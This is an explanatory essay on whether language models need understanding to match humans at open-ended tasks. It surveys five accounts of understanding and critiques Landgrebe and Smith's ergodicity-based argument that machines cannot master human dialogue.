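# Does surpassing humans at tasks require understanding? Language models, meaning and the approximation objection

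## The question, and what "understanding" can mean

Language models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then produce text. They answer questions, translate, write software and hold conversations, and they match or outperform people on a growing number of tests. Philosophers, linguists, cognitive scientists and engineers disagree about whether these programs understand any of it. The argument about machines in general goes back at least to Alan Turing's work of 1950, but language models have made the question hard, because earlier machines never talked well enough to raise serious doubt about the answer.

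The dispute centres on three claims. The *requirement claim* is that equalling or surpassing humans at open-ended tasks requires understanding. The *absence claim* is that language models do not understand. The *performance claim* is that language models equal or surpass humans at such tasks, or will. A task is open-ended when nobody can list its possible situations in advance. Free conversation is open-ended, but Go is not, because its rules fix every position that can arise.

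Many people would accept each of these three claims separately, but they cannot all be true if the claims about models' understanding and performance cover the same models. If matching people at open-ended tasks takes understanding, and language models have none, then language models do not match people at those tasks. Someone who says only that today's models lack understanding can accept the other two claims and expect a later model to acquire it. Otherwise at least one claim must be rejected, and the parties to the debate disagree about which.

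Jobst Landgrebe, an AI researcher, and the philosopher Barry Smith reject the performance claim. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), they maintain that a machine equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons, because human intelligence belongs to a kind of system that mathematics can model only in part. They keep this view in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), where they count language models among the partial models. They do accept the requirement claim. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they argued that even a machine that only processed insurance claims, and never spoke to anyone, would have to understand the texts exactly before its error rate could match a human's. Their case against the performance claim rests on the premise that nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of human dialogue, which does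 not depend on the requirement claim.

John Searle and Daniel Dennett reject the requirement claim instead. In Searle's best-known thought experiment, a man who knows noChinese follows a rulebook to answer Chinese messages convincingly without understanding them. Dennett had a low opinion of that thought experiment, but he also held that competence is possible without comprehension. Landgrebe and Smith rightly present their position as going one step further than Searle's, since he accepts that a machine could hold the conversation without understanding it and they deny that it could hold the conversation at all.

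Defenders of machine understanding reject the absence claim. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that current systems often do understand things, though less well than a scientific ideal would demand. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, conclude only that outright dismissal is premature. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) takes a middle position. It grants the models functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but denies them the embodied, experiential understanding that humans have. Whether this position rejects or endorses the absence claim depends on which sense of "understanding" is meant, as does much of the debate.

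### How a language model works

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments with no meaning of their own. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and converts to the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. From then on, the model works only with numbers. It replaces each token's number with a vector, a long list of values adjusted during training, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both animals and sports gear, but if "baseball" appears earlier in the text, the animal features can disappear.

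At the top of the stack the model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁ are the tokens so far, the output is

*p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

the probability of each candidate for the next token, given everything that precedes it. Training runs through a vast body of text and nudges the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, training minimises the sum of −log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁) over the text. To write, the program picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

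The most important part of a language model's prediction is the context it is conditioned on. Older recurrent networks read text word by word and had to compress everything earlier into a memory of fixed size, so by the end of a novel they had lost much of the first chapters. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, keeps every earlier token available, up to a length limit. A language model is therefore not a list of which word tends to follow which. Almost any passage longer than a sentence or two is new, so no list would have an entry for it.

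Researchers disagree about how much follows from such a simple training goal. In 2023, the ethicist David Leslie concluded from it that language models stitch strings together according to how likely they are to occur together, and so lack the basic capacity for semantics. Keller and Eisenmann reply that a simple goal does not imply simple machinery, since evolution selects only for survival and reproduction, yet animals have come to defend territories and form social bonds. Their reply is a reason not to infer a lack of understanding from a simple goal, but it gives no positive reason to think that language models understand.

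Learning to predict text is only the first stage of training. Developers next train the model on examples of instructions paired with good responses. Human raters then judge its outputs, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Developers also train reasoning models on problems with checkable results, such as mathematics and code, where the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The final model's output is therefore no longer just the most likely continuation of some internet text.

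Many current models also convert images or sound into tokens and process them in the same way as text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a further addition called the harness, which is ordinary computer code around the model that composes its prompts, calls tools such as a web browser on its behalf and feeds the results back in.

With so many parts, it is no longer obvious what "it" refers to when someone asks whether it understands. In *Machine understanding*, the framework Keller and Eisenmann draw on, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) recommend that every such question name a system and a target, in the form "Does S understand T?". The system might be a trained model alone, a model with internet access, or a model together with the person who prompts it. The target might be English grammar or logic problems, and understanding one does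 not imply understanding the other.

### Syntax, semantics and pragmatics

The debate is most often about understanding language, which linguists study at several levels. Syntax concerns how words combine. In the sentence "The bat is in the kitchen," for example, "the bat" is the subject and "in the kitchen" belongs with the verb, while "kitchen the in is bat the" is not English. Semantics concerns what the words mean and what would make the sentence true, which here depends on whether "bat" means the animal or the wooden bat used in baseball. Pragmatics concerns what a speaker does with the sentence in a situation, which can vary even when the words stay the same. A father might say it to help his daughter find her baseball things, while a host might say it to warn a guest who is about to open the kitchen door, and probably to ask her to keep it shut.

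In practice the levels interact. Landgrebe and Smith describe human interpretation as a syntactic step and a semantic step that keep revising each other as the sentence unfolds. Their semantic step assigns meaning in context, so it includes much of what others call pragmatics. They accept that machines mimic the syntactic step quite effectively for written text, so their objection concerns the semantic step.

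Philosophers also use "syntax" more loosely. Those who follow Searle in saying that computers have syntax without semantics mean that a computer handles symbols by rule, regardless of what they mean. Grammar is only one case of such rule-following. *Form* is the observable side of language, its marks, sounds or tokens apart from their meaning. *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* treats the syntax-only position as the most extreme denial of machine understanding, and counters it with the hidden representations that neural networks now develop in training. Whether such representations amount to semantics depends on what one takes understanding to be.

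### Five accounts of understanding

There is no generally accepted definition of understanding. In a 2023 survey of the debate, Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer characterised it as causal knowledge about concepts, where a concept is an internal mental model of something in the world or of oneself. Three years later, Chen and colleagues set out two core accounts instead of a single definition. One treats understanding as an ability and the other as an internal model. Either account can be combined with one or both of two further requirements, the right causal history and subjective experience. Chen and colleagues include communicative intention only as something that certain critics require of the causal history. It should be listed separately, because something can be reliably linked to the world without intending anything, as a thermometer is.

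In one of their examples, two programs predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP uses a table of measured distances. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. On some test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION, which ignores air resistance, gets 76%. Someone who thinks performance on the test *constitutes* understanding has to rank LOOK-UP higher. Someone who thinks performance is only *evidence* of understanding can also consider how the programs work, and can prefer EQUATION because it contains the relation between distance and time rather than a list of distances.

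On the ability account, to understand something is to respond correctly to it across varied cases. The account draws on the behaviourists, who identified mental states with tendencies to behave, and on Ludwig Wittgenstein, for whom the meaning of a word lay in its use. These ideas lead easily to the view that whoever uses "bottle" properly in all sorts of contexts understands it. Engineers come close to this account when they infer understanding from scores on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. It is important that the cases are varied. LOOK-UP fails as soon as someone enters a time that is not in its table, so EQUATION can also come out ahead on the ability account, provided the test is wide enough. The relevant evidence is success on new cases, preferably unlike the training material, and correct answers about what would have happened if things had been different.

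Nobody can test every case, however, and success on a finite number of tests may have a simpler cause than understanding. Clever Hans, an early twentieth-century horse, seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues in its trainer's body language. *Does Machine Understanding Require Consciousness?* raises the same worry about machine learning. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) points out that researchers have long faced such questions about animals and infants.

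The internal-model account focuses on what causes a system's success. A system understands something when a structure inside it represents the state of that thing and helps produce the system's outputs. Mitchell and Krakauer's definition belongs here, as do Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, whom *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?* counts among those who think language models acquire real aspects of meaning. Freeborn's mixed version has three conditions: the internal model must track real regularities, stable principles must couple it to its target, and it must support reliable prediction.

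To find evidence of an internal model, researchers try to read a fact off a network's internal activity, or they alter that activity and watch whether the output changes to match. Altering the activity gives stronger evidence, because a network can encode information without using it. Chen and colleagues give the analogy of a person whose brain demonstrably encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who keeps misapplying it; few would say that she understands the law. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that a neat mapping between internal states and outside facts does not prove that the states represent those facts, because networks sensitive to different properties of their input can have similar internal geometry.

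An ability or an internal model may not determine what a system's words are *about*, so some people demand grounded reference, a connection of the right sort between words and things. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad defends a strict version, on which the connection has to run through perception and action. On a more lenient version, a community's use of the words is enough. People today can refer to Napoleon without having met him because their use of the name goes back through other speakers to him. Some philosophers think language models can refer in the same way, since their training text comes from people in that chain.

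Here the evidence is the system's history, which no test of present performance can replace. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learnt about a patient, Alex. Its internal state would now be the same if it had treated a different Alex with similar troubles. Anyone who feels that the therapist understands only the Alex it has met is relying on history alone.

Communicative intention is a speaker's intention to get something across to a hearer. Paul Grice built a theory of meaning on it, and the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller have applied the idea to language models. On their account, understanding an utterance means recovering what the speaker meant to convey. The guest at the kitchen door understands once she grasps that her host wants her to stay out. Landgrebe and Smith similarly describe dialogue as an exchange in which each partner pursues intentions that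 the other's replies keep changing. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, the charge that language models are "stochastic parrots", which string words together by probability with no meaning behind them, works only on a Gricean, referential conception of meaning.

It is less clear what would show that a system has communicative intentions. One would look for goals that persist when the wording changes, adjust to the hearer's replies, and explain why the system produced that particular sentence. Sceptics will answer that a trained tendency can look the same from outside. *Six misconceptions about large language models* recommends reserving words like "belief" and "intention" for carefully specified functional roles, which leaves open that a model might have intentions in a minimal sense.

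Finally, some hold that understanding involves conscious experience. The philosopher Stephen Turner gives the example of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is. The mother means that the girl lacks the experience, even if she knows the word. Understanding a person in grief may likewise take some acquaintance with grief. Evidence is scarcest on this account, because there is no accepted way to measure experience, and people's feeling that they understand something is an unreliable guide to whether they do. Chen and colleagues also point to a weaker reading that explains the same examples, which is that perhaps one can build an adequate internal model of love only by having been in love. The experience would then cause the understanding without being part of it. Other accounts, such as the philosopher Henk de Regt's, do not depend on subjective awareness.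 According to Brain Inspired's podcast episode *BI 225 Henk De Regt*, he and his colleagues have begun work on a possible common benchmark of understanding for humans and machines.

### Knowledge, intelligence and consciousness

Understanding is easy to confuse with knowledge. Philosophers standardly take knowledge to involve true belief, and a person can acquire a piece of it in a second from someone reliable. Understanding is harder to acquire. According to criteria that the philosopher Michael Hannon identified and *Understanding Is a Process* takes up, understanding is an achievement and more than the receipt of information, it comes in degrees, and it shows itself in abilities, especially the grasp of connections. It may not even require truth, since physicists understand motion better with the help of frictionless planes, which don't exist. Some philosophers still count understanding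 as a kind of knowledge. This matters for machines because it is controversial whether AI systems have beliefs at all. If they have none, and if understanding is a kind of knowledge and knowledge requires belief, then they lack understanding regardless of what they can do.

Intelligence is a general capacity, whereas understanding is always understanding of something. Landgrebe and Smith use "intelligence" for the ability to respond adequately to a new situation without any preparation. They reject a broader definition by Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, in terms of complex goals in complex environments. They object that by this standard a roundworm one millimetre long with 302 neurons is intelligent, because it can reproduce in a compost heap. Even if the worm's ability to live in compost counts as intelligence, hardly anyone would say that it understands compost.

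Being conscious means having any experiences at all. A newborn baby is conscious but understands very little. Only one of the five accounts makes experience a condition of understanding, so an argument that machines cannot be conscious does not by itself show that they cannot understand. Landgrebe and Smith explicitly set consciousness aside and ask only whether a machine can interpret complex texts and engage in dialogue.

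### Three test cases

The accounts differ on ordinary cases, such as whether a pocket calculator understands arithmetic, whether a student who has memorised the answers to an exam on falling bodies understands how bodies fall, and whether a person blind from birth who uses the word "red" correctly understands it.

| Account | Calculator: arithmetic | Memorising student: falling bodies | Blind speaker: "red" |
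|---|---|---|---|
| Ability across varied cases | Yes for sums, no for knowing when to use them | No | Yes in conversation, no in sorting paint by sight |
| Internal model | Yes, a narrow one | No | Yes |
| Grounded reference | At most through its makers | Yes | Yes through the community, no through sight |
| Communicative intention | No | Yes | Yes |
| Conscious experience | No | Conscious, but has never seen why the answers hold | Conscious, but not of red |

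The calculator has a better claim to understanding addition than one might expect. It returns the right sum for numbers that nobody has typed into it before, so it is not a LOOK-UP. Its circuits carry out the steps of addition on states that stand for numbers. Its claim to understand anything broader is weaker. It cannot tell whether a shopping problem calls for multiplication or division, and it would clearly fail Mitchell and Krakauer's requirement of causal knowledge about concepts. Reference is an awkward test here, because numbers have no causal effects and people don't physically encounter them either. Any link between the digits and apples or coins comes from the engineers who built the device and the people who use it.

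The student is nearly the opposite of the calculator. Suppose he has memorised how far a stone falls in one, two and three seconds, but cannot work out how far it falls in two and a half. In that respect he is like LOOK-UP. Yet he has dropped many things himself, his words refer as well as anyone's, he grasps what the examiner wants and he intends his answers for her. He may even feel that he understands. If grounding, intention or consciousness were enough for understanding, he would understand falling bodies. He plainly does not, though he does understand the sentences on the exam paper. Chen and colleagues therefore seem right to treat causal history and experience as additions to an ability or a model, and intention can be treated the same way.

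Versions of the same account can disagree about the blind speaker. She can say that red is closer to orange than to green, that ripe tomatoes are red, and what a driver should do at a red light. Most people would be reluctant to deny that she understands the word, but most would also agree that she is missing something. Those who hold the lenient grounding account can explain the reluctance, and those who hold the strict grounding account or the experience account can explain the sense that something is missing. Of the three cases, hers is the closest to that of a language model trained only on text, which includes many sentences about red but no red things. Unlike the model, though, she can connect the rest of her vocabulary to the world through hearing, touch and a life among other speakers.

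These differences matter because the three claims contradict one another only if "understanding" has the same sense in all of them. On the ability account, the requirement claim is true almost by definition, because equalling people at open-ended tasks means responding correctly across varied cases. The absence claim is then little more than a denial of the performance claim. On the experience account, the absence claim looks strong to many, but the requirement claim looks weak, because it is hard to name a question about red that a good enough internal model would get wrong for lack of the experience. It is a substantive question whether a system could succeed at open-ended tasks without internal models, without grounding or without intention. If a sceptic argues for the requirement claim with ability in mind and for the absence claim with experience in mind, both arguments may be good,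 but together they show nothing about what language models can do.

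## Landgrebe and Smith's argument that machines cannot master open-ended language

Landgrebe and Smith's case against the performance claim concerns what machines can do, so it does not turn on which account of understanding is right. They set it out for dialogue in 2019. In their book, which appeared in 2022, they extended it to human intelligence as a whole, and in October 2026 they restated it in terms of statistical learning theory, the mathematics of learning from samples. Put together, the three versions give this argument:

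1. A machine with artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have to master human dialogue.
2. A computer can reproduce a behaviour only by running an adequate mathematical model of it.
3. Human dialogue is the behaviour of a complex system, namely human beings in their natural and social surroundings.
4. Complex systems behave non-ergodically, so samples of their past behaviour never adequately represent their future behaviour.
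5. Therefore nobody can obtain an adequate model of human dialogue, either by writing down equations or by training a network on data.
6. Therefore no computer will master human dialogue, and none will have AGI.

Landgrebe and Smith have changed how they argue for the fifth step. In 2019, they reviewed the available types of mathematical model and argued that none fits dialogue. In their book, they start from the brain, a complex system that they think no mathematical model can emulate on a computer. The second edition, published in 2025, keeps the core argument. They link ergodicity to machine learning most clearly in 2026, when they made that link the formal core of their case.

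An anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) quotes Landgrebe and Smith's definition of AGI. An AI qualifies if its intelligence equals or exceeds that of humans, or if it copes with the problems of the human world about as adequately as humans do. The second criterion does not specify how the machine must work.

In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith argued only that dialogue is necessary for AGI. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, points out that in their book they call mastery of language both necessary and sufficient. Their impossibility argument depends only on the necessity, but the sufficiency commits them to calling a machine an AGI if it ever did master language.

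Landgrebe and Smith's reasons for thinking that an AGI must be able to converse are mostly practical. They say that a robot hauling waste would have to follow spoken instructions and warnings, and that a robot police officer at an accident would have to find the right words for shaken people. These examples show that an AGI would be much less useful if it could not converse, but not that it would be unintelligent. Their definition supports the premise better, because conversation is among the problems of the human world, and a machine that cannot manage it does not cope as well as humans do. This supports a narrower conclusion, since a machine could fail at conversation and still beat people at other open-ended tasks, such as writing software or designing experiments.

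They also set a demanding standard for success. The machine should hold convincing conversations of any length without requiring special effort from its human partner, take the initiative as people do, speak aloud, and see the person it is talking to. They consider meeting these criteria strong evidence of AGI. Requiring speech and sight for AGI would be too strict, since blind people and people who cannot speak have general intelligence. The first demand, that people can pursue their aims in conversation without adjusting to the machine, is more reasonable.

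The premise about models concerns adequate models, which need not be perfect. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, explains that a model is adequate in the book's sense if its predictions are accurate enough for the task at hand. It is less clear what the model must represent. A Go program needs a model of good moves but not of a human player. Critics who think that an approximation is enough, or that a machine may succeed in its own way, ask why conversation should be different.

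### Logic systems and complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith call something a logic system if explicit equations or rules capture its behaviour. For example, one can separate clockwork from the rest of the universe, list the forces on its parts and calculate what it will do. Every computer is also a logic system, even when it runs a language model with billions of parameters. Landgrebe and Smith complain that AI researchers often confuse "complex" with "complicated". A language model is extremely complicated, but it is not complex by Landgrebe and Smith's definition.

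Complex systems have properties that they take from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. Simon, a philosopher at the University of Montreal, lists the seven that they give in the book:

| Property | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary character | Elements and kinds of interaction come and go, and the system's boundary shifts | A language gains words and loses others |
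| Element-dependent interactions | Different kinds of element play different roles, and the roles can change | Enzymes and the energy carrier ATP do different jobs in a cell |
| Force overlay | All four basic physical forces typically act together | Electrical forces drive the body's chemistry while gravity pulls on its blood |
| Non-ergodic behaviour | Averages over the possible states do not predict the system's path | Average incomes do not predict one person's career |
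| Drivenness | A steady supply of energy keeps the system out of equilibrium | Food keeps an animal going |
| Context dependence | The interface with the environment keeps changing | Air and food become part of the body |
| Chaos | Small differences at the start can lead to large ones later | Tiny disturbances can change next month's weather |

Landgrebe and Smith (2023) hold that partial models of complex systems, such as language models, are still possible. *Why machines do not understand* compares a machine's emulation of the human mind and body to a weather forecast, which partially emulates the weather.

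The human organism surely has most of these properties, but so does a computer, considered as a physical object. All four forces act inside a chip, which also gives off heat and needs a steady supply of power. If a computer is still a logic system, it must be because its bits follow strict rules whatever the silicon is doing. So whether something counts as complex depends on the level at which we describe it, and the brain's complexity does not necessarily mean that what it does in a conversation is complex. Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's own university, accepts for the sake of argument that the brain is a complex system and says the real question is whether cognition is one, or has to be.

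Landgrebe and Smith answer that intelligent behaviour requires the entire system. Their evidence is that psychiatric illness and intoxication greatly damage thought while disturbing only part of the brain's functioning. This shows that human thought depends on the condition of the brain, but not that thinking requires every property of the brain. A faulty power supply will also ruin a calculation, but we can describe what the program calculates without modelling the power supply.

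### Ergodicity and Peters's gamble

The property that matters most for machine learning is non-ergodicity. Suppose that a quantity *X* changes randomly over time. There are two ways to average it. The time average follows a single run for a very long time. The ensemble average, written E[*X*], looks at many parallel runs and averages across them. The process is ergodic if the two agree for almost every run:

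lim (*T* → ∞) (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *X*(*t*) d*t* = E[*X*].

Repeated throws of a fair die are ergodic. The average is 3.5 whether one person throws a single die for years or a million people throw one die each. More strictly, an ergodic system has no separate regions that trap it. Any region of its possible states that the system can never enter or leave has a probability of either 0 or 1.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow a gamble from Ole Peters, who works on ergodicity in economics, to show how far apart the two averages can be. In each round, a coin toss multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The ensemble average of the growth factor is

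½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05,

which is a gain of 5% a round. But a single player who keeps playing will win about half the rounds and lose about half. One win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the growth factor per round is √0.9 ≈ 0.949. The typical player loses about 5% a round.

If everyone starts with $100, the four equally likely outcomes after two rounds are $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, yet three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds the average is about $13,150, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 52 cents. A few extraordinarily lucky players account for nearly all of the average. Landgrebe and Smith use the example to show that what is true across many cases can be badly wrong about the case one is in.

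The gamble can still be modelled mathematically, however. A few lines of arithmetic gave both averages, and anyone who watched several hundred rounds could estimate the odds and the multipliers. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection and reply that such a simple example does not generalise to real complex systems, and that non-ergodic phenomena are not regular, meaning that they lack recurrent patterns. But then the obstacle to modelling is the lack of recurrent patterns, and the gamble shows that a non-ergodic process can have them. Conversation has many, including its grammar and the ways people greet each other, apologise and change the subject.

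### Why they conclude that no sample of past language suffices

Supervised learning adjusts a function *f* until it does well on *n* examples. Each example pairs an input *x*ᵢ with a correct output *y*ᵢ, and a loss function ℓ measures how far *f* is from the correct output. The average loss on the examples is the *empirical risk*:

*R̂*(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ).

What one really wants to know is the *true risk*, the loss to expect on cases that come from a distribution *D*:

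*R*(*f*) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼*D* [ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)].

For a language model, *x* is the text so far and *y* is the next token. The first stage of training reduces empirical risk, which is averaged over the training text.

Low risk on fresh test examples is good evidence of low true risk if training, testing and later use all draw on the same distribution. A distribution shift occurs when the distribution in later use, *D*₁, differs from the training distribution, *D*₀. Good results on *D*₀ then do not guarantee good results on *D*₁. In the 2019 paper's example, a spam filter learns from emails that people have already sorted, and it makes mistakes on emails unlike those.

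None of this is controversial, but Landgrebe and Smith also claim that *D*₁ always differs from *D*₀ where human intelligence is involved, because people and their surroundings are non-ergodic. They argue that more text would not help, because all of it comes from the past and people can do something new at any time. Their book, as quoted in Astral Codex Ten's review, describes the data as coming from a "constantly changing, evasive distribution".

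Landgrebe and Smith assert, without deriving it, that non-ergodicity implies distribution shift, but this is false as a general rule. Suppose a bag contains two trick coins, one with two heads and one with two tails, and someone draws a coin at random and tosses it forever. The process is non-ergodic, since a single run gives all heads or all tails while the ensemble average is half heads. Yet the distribution of runs never changes, so a program trained on the records of many earlier runs would predict every toss after the first without error. Distribution shift can also occur when a process is ergodic. In a perfectly stable climate, daily temperatures could be ergodic over the centuries, but a program trained only on January temperatures would still fail in July.

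A language model resembles the program that predicts the coins in two respects. Its training text comes from a vast number of people, so it includes many runs, and the conversation so far gives a good deal of evidence about which sort of run it is. The comparison is limited, because people invent words and things happen that nobody has written about. Landgrebe and Smith are right that real conversation involves distribution shift, even if non-ergodicity is the wrong reason for thinking so.

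How much harm a shift does depends on its size. Suppose the loss is 1 for an unacceptable reply and 0 for an acceptable one. Let *d* be the largest difference between the probabilities that *D*₀ and *D*₁ give to any set of cases. Then

risk under *D*₁ ≤ risk under *D*₀ + *d*.

If a model gives unacceptable replies in 3% of cases under *D*₀, and *d* is 0.04, then it does so in at most 7% of cases under *D*₁. Showing that the distributions differ establishes only that *d* is greater than zero. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that the shift is large and that it makes replies worse. For open-ended conversation *d* may well be large, in which case the inequality guarantees little, but that doesn't prove the model will fail.

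People also learn from a limited past, and no theorem guarantees that they will do well tomorrow. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the human brain can handle new situations without any preparation, which is what they mean by intelligence. But they are strict materialists and don't credit the brain with anything non-physical, so their own view implies that some physical systems cope with distribution shift, although nobody can say mathematically how. This leaves open whether a trained network could also cope, which their argument was supposed to settle.

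### Three hurdles for a machine in conversation

Landgrebe and Smith's 2019 paper deals more directly with actual conversation. In it, they describe three hurdles they call insurmountable: no known type of mathematical model fits dialogue, there could never be enough data to train a machine for it, and what people say does not contain the interpretations that connect one utterance to the next.

Landgrebe and Smith support their claim about models by surveying the types that were available. Differential equations work for heat spreading from a source, but a conversation has far too many variables. Models of Brownian motion, which economists use for share prices, assume that each change is independent of the past, that the statistics stay the same over time and that the changes follow a bell curve. Dialogue violates all three assumptions. Hidden Markov models need the Markov property, meaning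 that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state.

Landgrebe and Smith use a conversation between Mary and Jack to show why dialogue lacks this property. In the seventh round, Mary says something that Jack can interpret only by thinking back to the third round. It reminds him of an experience that Mary knows nothing about, and he replies with that experience in mind. His reply makes perfect sense to him, but Mary does not expect it at all. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no one can formalise the relation between an utterance and its interpretation. They call such events "erratic" and compare them to radioactive decay, which happens regardless of what came before.

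The comparison with decay does not help them. Jack's reply depends heavily on what came before in the conversation and in his life. Physicists cannot say when a particular atom will decay, but they can predict very accurately how much of a sample will decay in an hour. In the same paper, Landgrebe and Smith even use decay as an example of something that differential equations describe well.

Mary and Jack do show that a conversation is not Markovian if its "state" is just the latest utterance. But one can define the state differently. Let *s*ₜ be the whole text so far:

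*s*ₜ = (*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₜ).

The next state is *s*ₜ with one more token, and its probability, *p*(*x*ₜ₊₁ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ), depends only on *s*ₜ, so the process now has the Markov property by construction. A transformer computes this probability from the preceding text, so it can use the third round as readily as the sixth if both fit within its length limit. Dependence on the distant past was difficult for the recurrent networks that Landgrebe and Smith discussed in 2019, but it does not prevent mathematical modelling. They also mentioned GPT-2, an early transformer from OpenAI, and correctly described it as predicting each word from the symbols before it, but they did not reconsider their point about the Markov property.

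Jack's private experience is still missing from the text, but Mary has no access to it either. A machine in her place could guess or ask, as she would. A machine in Jack's place would need to give Mary a sensible reply, but not necessarily the one Jack would have given. Landgrebe and Smith measure a machine's accuracy by how often its utterances match human expectations, and at most points in a conversation many different utterances would match them.

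Their claim about data rests on the variety of human dialogue, which they say is as great as that of human culture and behaviour as a whole. Recorded interviews are too stylised to cover this variety, and recordings from Siri and Alexa only show how people talk to machines. Once tone of voice, gestures and facial expressions are included, almost every combination is rare.

The variety of language cannot be what stops machines from mastering it, though. There are infinitely many possible English sentences, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that machines handle the syntax of written text quite effectively. A model does not need to have seen a sentence before if it has learnt patterns that the sentence shares with others. So they need the further claim that patterns of meaning in context recur too rarely to be learnt. They do say that dialogues are "not repetitive, but erratic", but they grant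 that there could be enough data for very stereotyped dialogues, such as booking a haircut or a hotel room. Many conversations are less stereotyped than a haircut booking but more stereotyped than a quarrel between spouses, and Landgrebe and Smith do not say at what point in that range learning should fail.

Reinforcement learning might overcome a shortage of recordings, because the machine learns from scores on its own attempts. This works well for Go, where a program can count captured stones and territory. Landgrebe and Smith argued in 2019 that it could not work for dialogue, because a conversation has no equivalent of winning that a machine could score generally, repeatedly, consistently and automatically. They noted that XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot, was designed to maximise the number of turns in each session, and they understandably doubted that this would impress anyone. They also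 rejected methods that infer a score from observed behaviour, arguing that too few patterns in dialogue repeat often enough.

Developers have since found a way to produce scores from the human ratings used in training. Raters compare pairs of replies, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to give each reply *a* a number *r*(*a*). In a common version, the probability that a rater prefers reply *a* to reply *b* is

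1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))).

The reward model can then score replies that no rater has seen, which makes the scoring repeatable and automatic. It is less clear that the scoring is general and consistent, since raters disagree with one another and may favour replies that merely please them. Landgrebe and Smith now say that public leaderboards that rank models by users' votes seem to measure how persuasive outputs are to typical users rather than performance in long, consequential exchanges. The same worry about what scores measure applies to reward models, but it differs from their 2019 objection that there was nothing to score.

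The remaining problem is that the text doesn't contain its own interpretation, and Landgrebe and Smith's best examples illustrate this. One begins, "The salmon caught the smelt because it was quick." In the next sentence, the otter catches "it" because "it" was slow. On the natural reading, "it" is the salmon throughout, which is quick enough to catch a smelt but too slow to escape an otter. To see this, a reader has to know something about the animals and how they hunt that neither sentence states.

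Another of their examples is "After Paris we need to get to Abbeville before nightfall." Two British tourists having this conversation are on their way to Normandy and may be worried about when the battlefield memorials close. Two Oklahoma truck drivers having it are driving from Paris, Texas, to Abbeville, Louisiana, and may be worried about traffic on Interstate 49.

A single utterance often does not determine its interpretation, but what is missing from one conversation may be present in other texts. There are books about what otters eat, and maps and travel guides for both Abbevilles. People also often make their interpretations explicit, for example when they ask what someone meant, explain a joke or clear up a misunderstanding. Landgrebe and Smith themselves observe that one can infer a listener's interpretation from what the listener says next, but they think that interpretations can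 never serve as training data because nobody observes them directly. This does not follow, because indirect evidence can be good enough to learn from.

Silence is harder for a machine to handle. A pause may mean that someone considers the conversation over, wants a break or is in a battle of wills. Transcripts seldom record whether the other person was looking at his phone or fiddling nervously with something. Landgrebe and Smith add that reacting properly to a pause takes a lifetime of human experience and an intention, such as wanting to reconcile. A camera and a microphone would supply some of the missing cues, but not the intention. Landgrebe and Smith think that any entity with real intentions, even one without human biology, could evolve to converse. It would have to be able to modify itself as our ancestors' genes changed over some three million years, and it would need enough time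 and environmental pressure.

### From "no known mathematics" to "impossible"

Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith's book makes complex systems impossible to model "almost by definition". In a passage he quotes, they characterise complex systems as those that no one can model in a way that yields predictions reliable enough for technology. If this is the definition, complex systems trivially resist modelling, but we must show that human dialogue resists modelling before we can call it complex. An argument that starts from the complexity of dialogue would therefore assume its conclusion.

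Landgrebe and Smith can avoid this by defining complex systems through the seven properties, as they usually do. The claim that human beings are complex systems is then factual and plausible. But the claim that complex systems resist modelling is no longer trivial, and the properties do not obviously imply it. Chaos, for example, is compatible with having exactly the right equations. Physicists know the equations for three bodies that attract one another by gravity, but cannot predict the motion far ahead when it is chaotic. The 2026 paper has to rely mostly on non-ergodicity to rule out a model, and its argument depends on the faulty inference from non-ergodicity to distribution shift.

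In 2019, Landgrebe and Smith said that modelling dialogue was impossible "given our current mathematics", but they allowed that someone might one day propose a suitable type of model. In their book, according to Astral Codex Ten's reviewer, they go further and say that a solution cannot be found "for a priori reasons of mathematics", and that better data, hardware, software or brains would make no difference.

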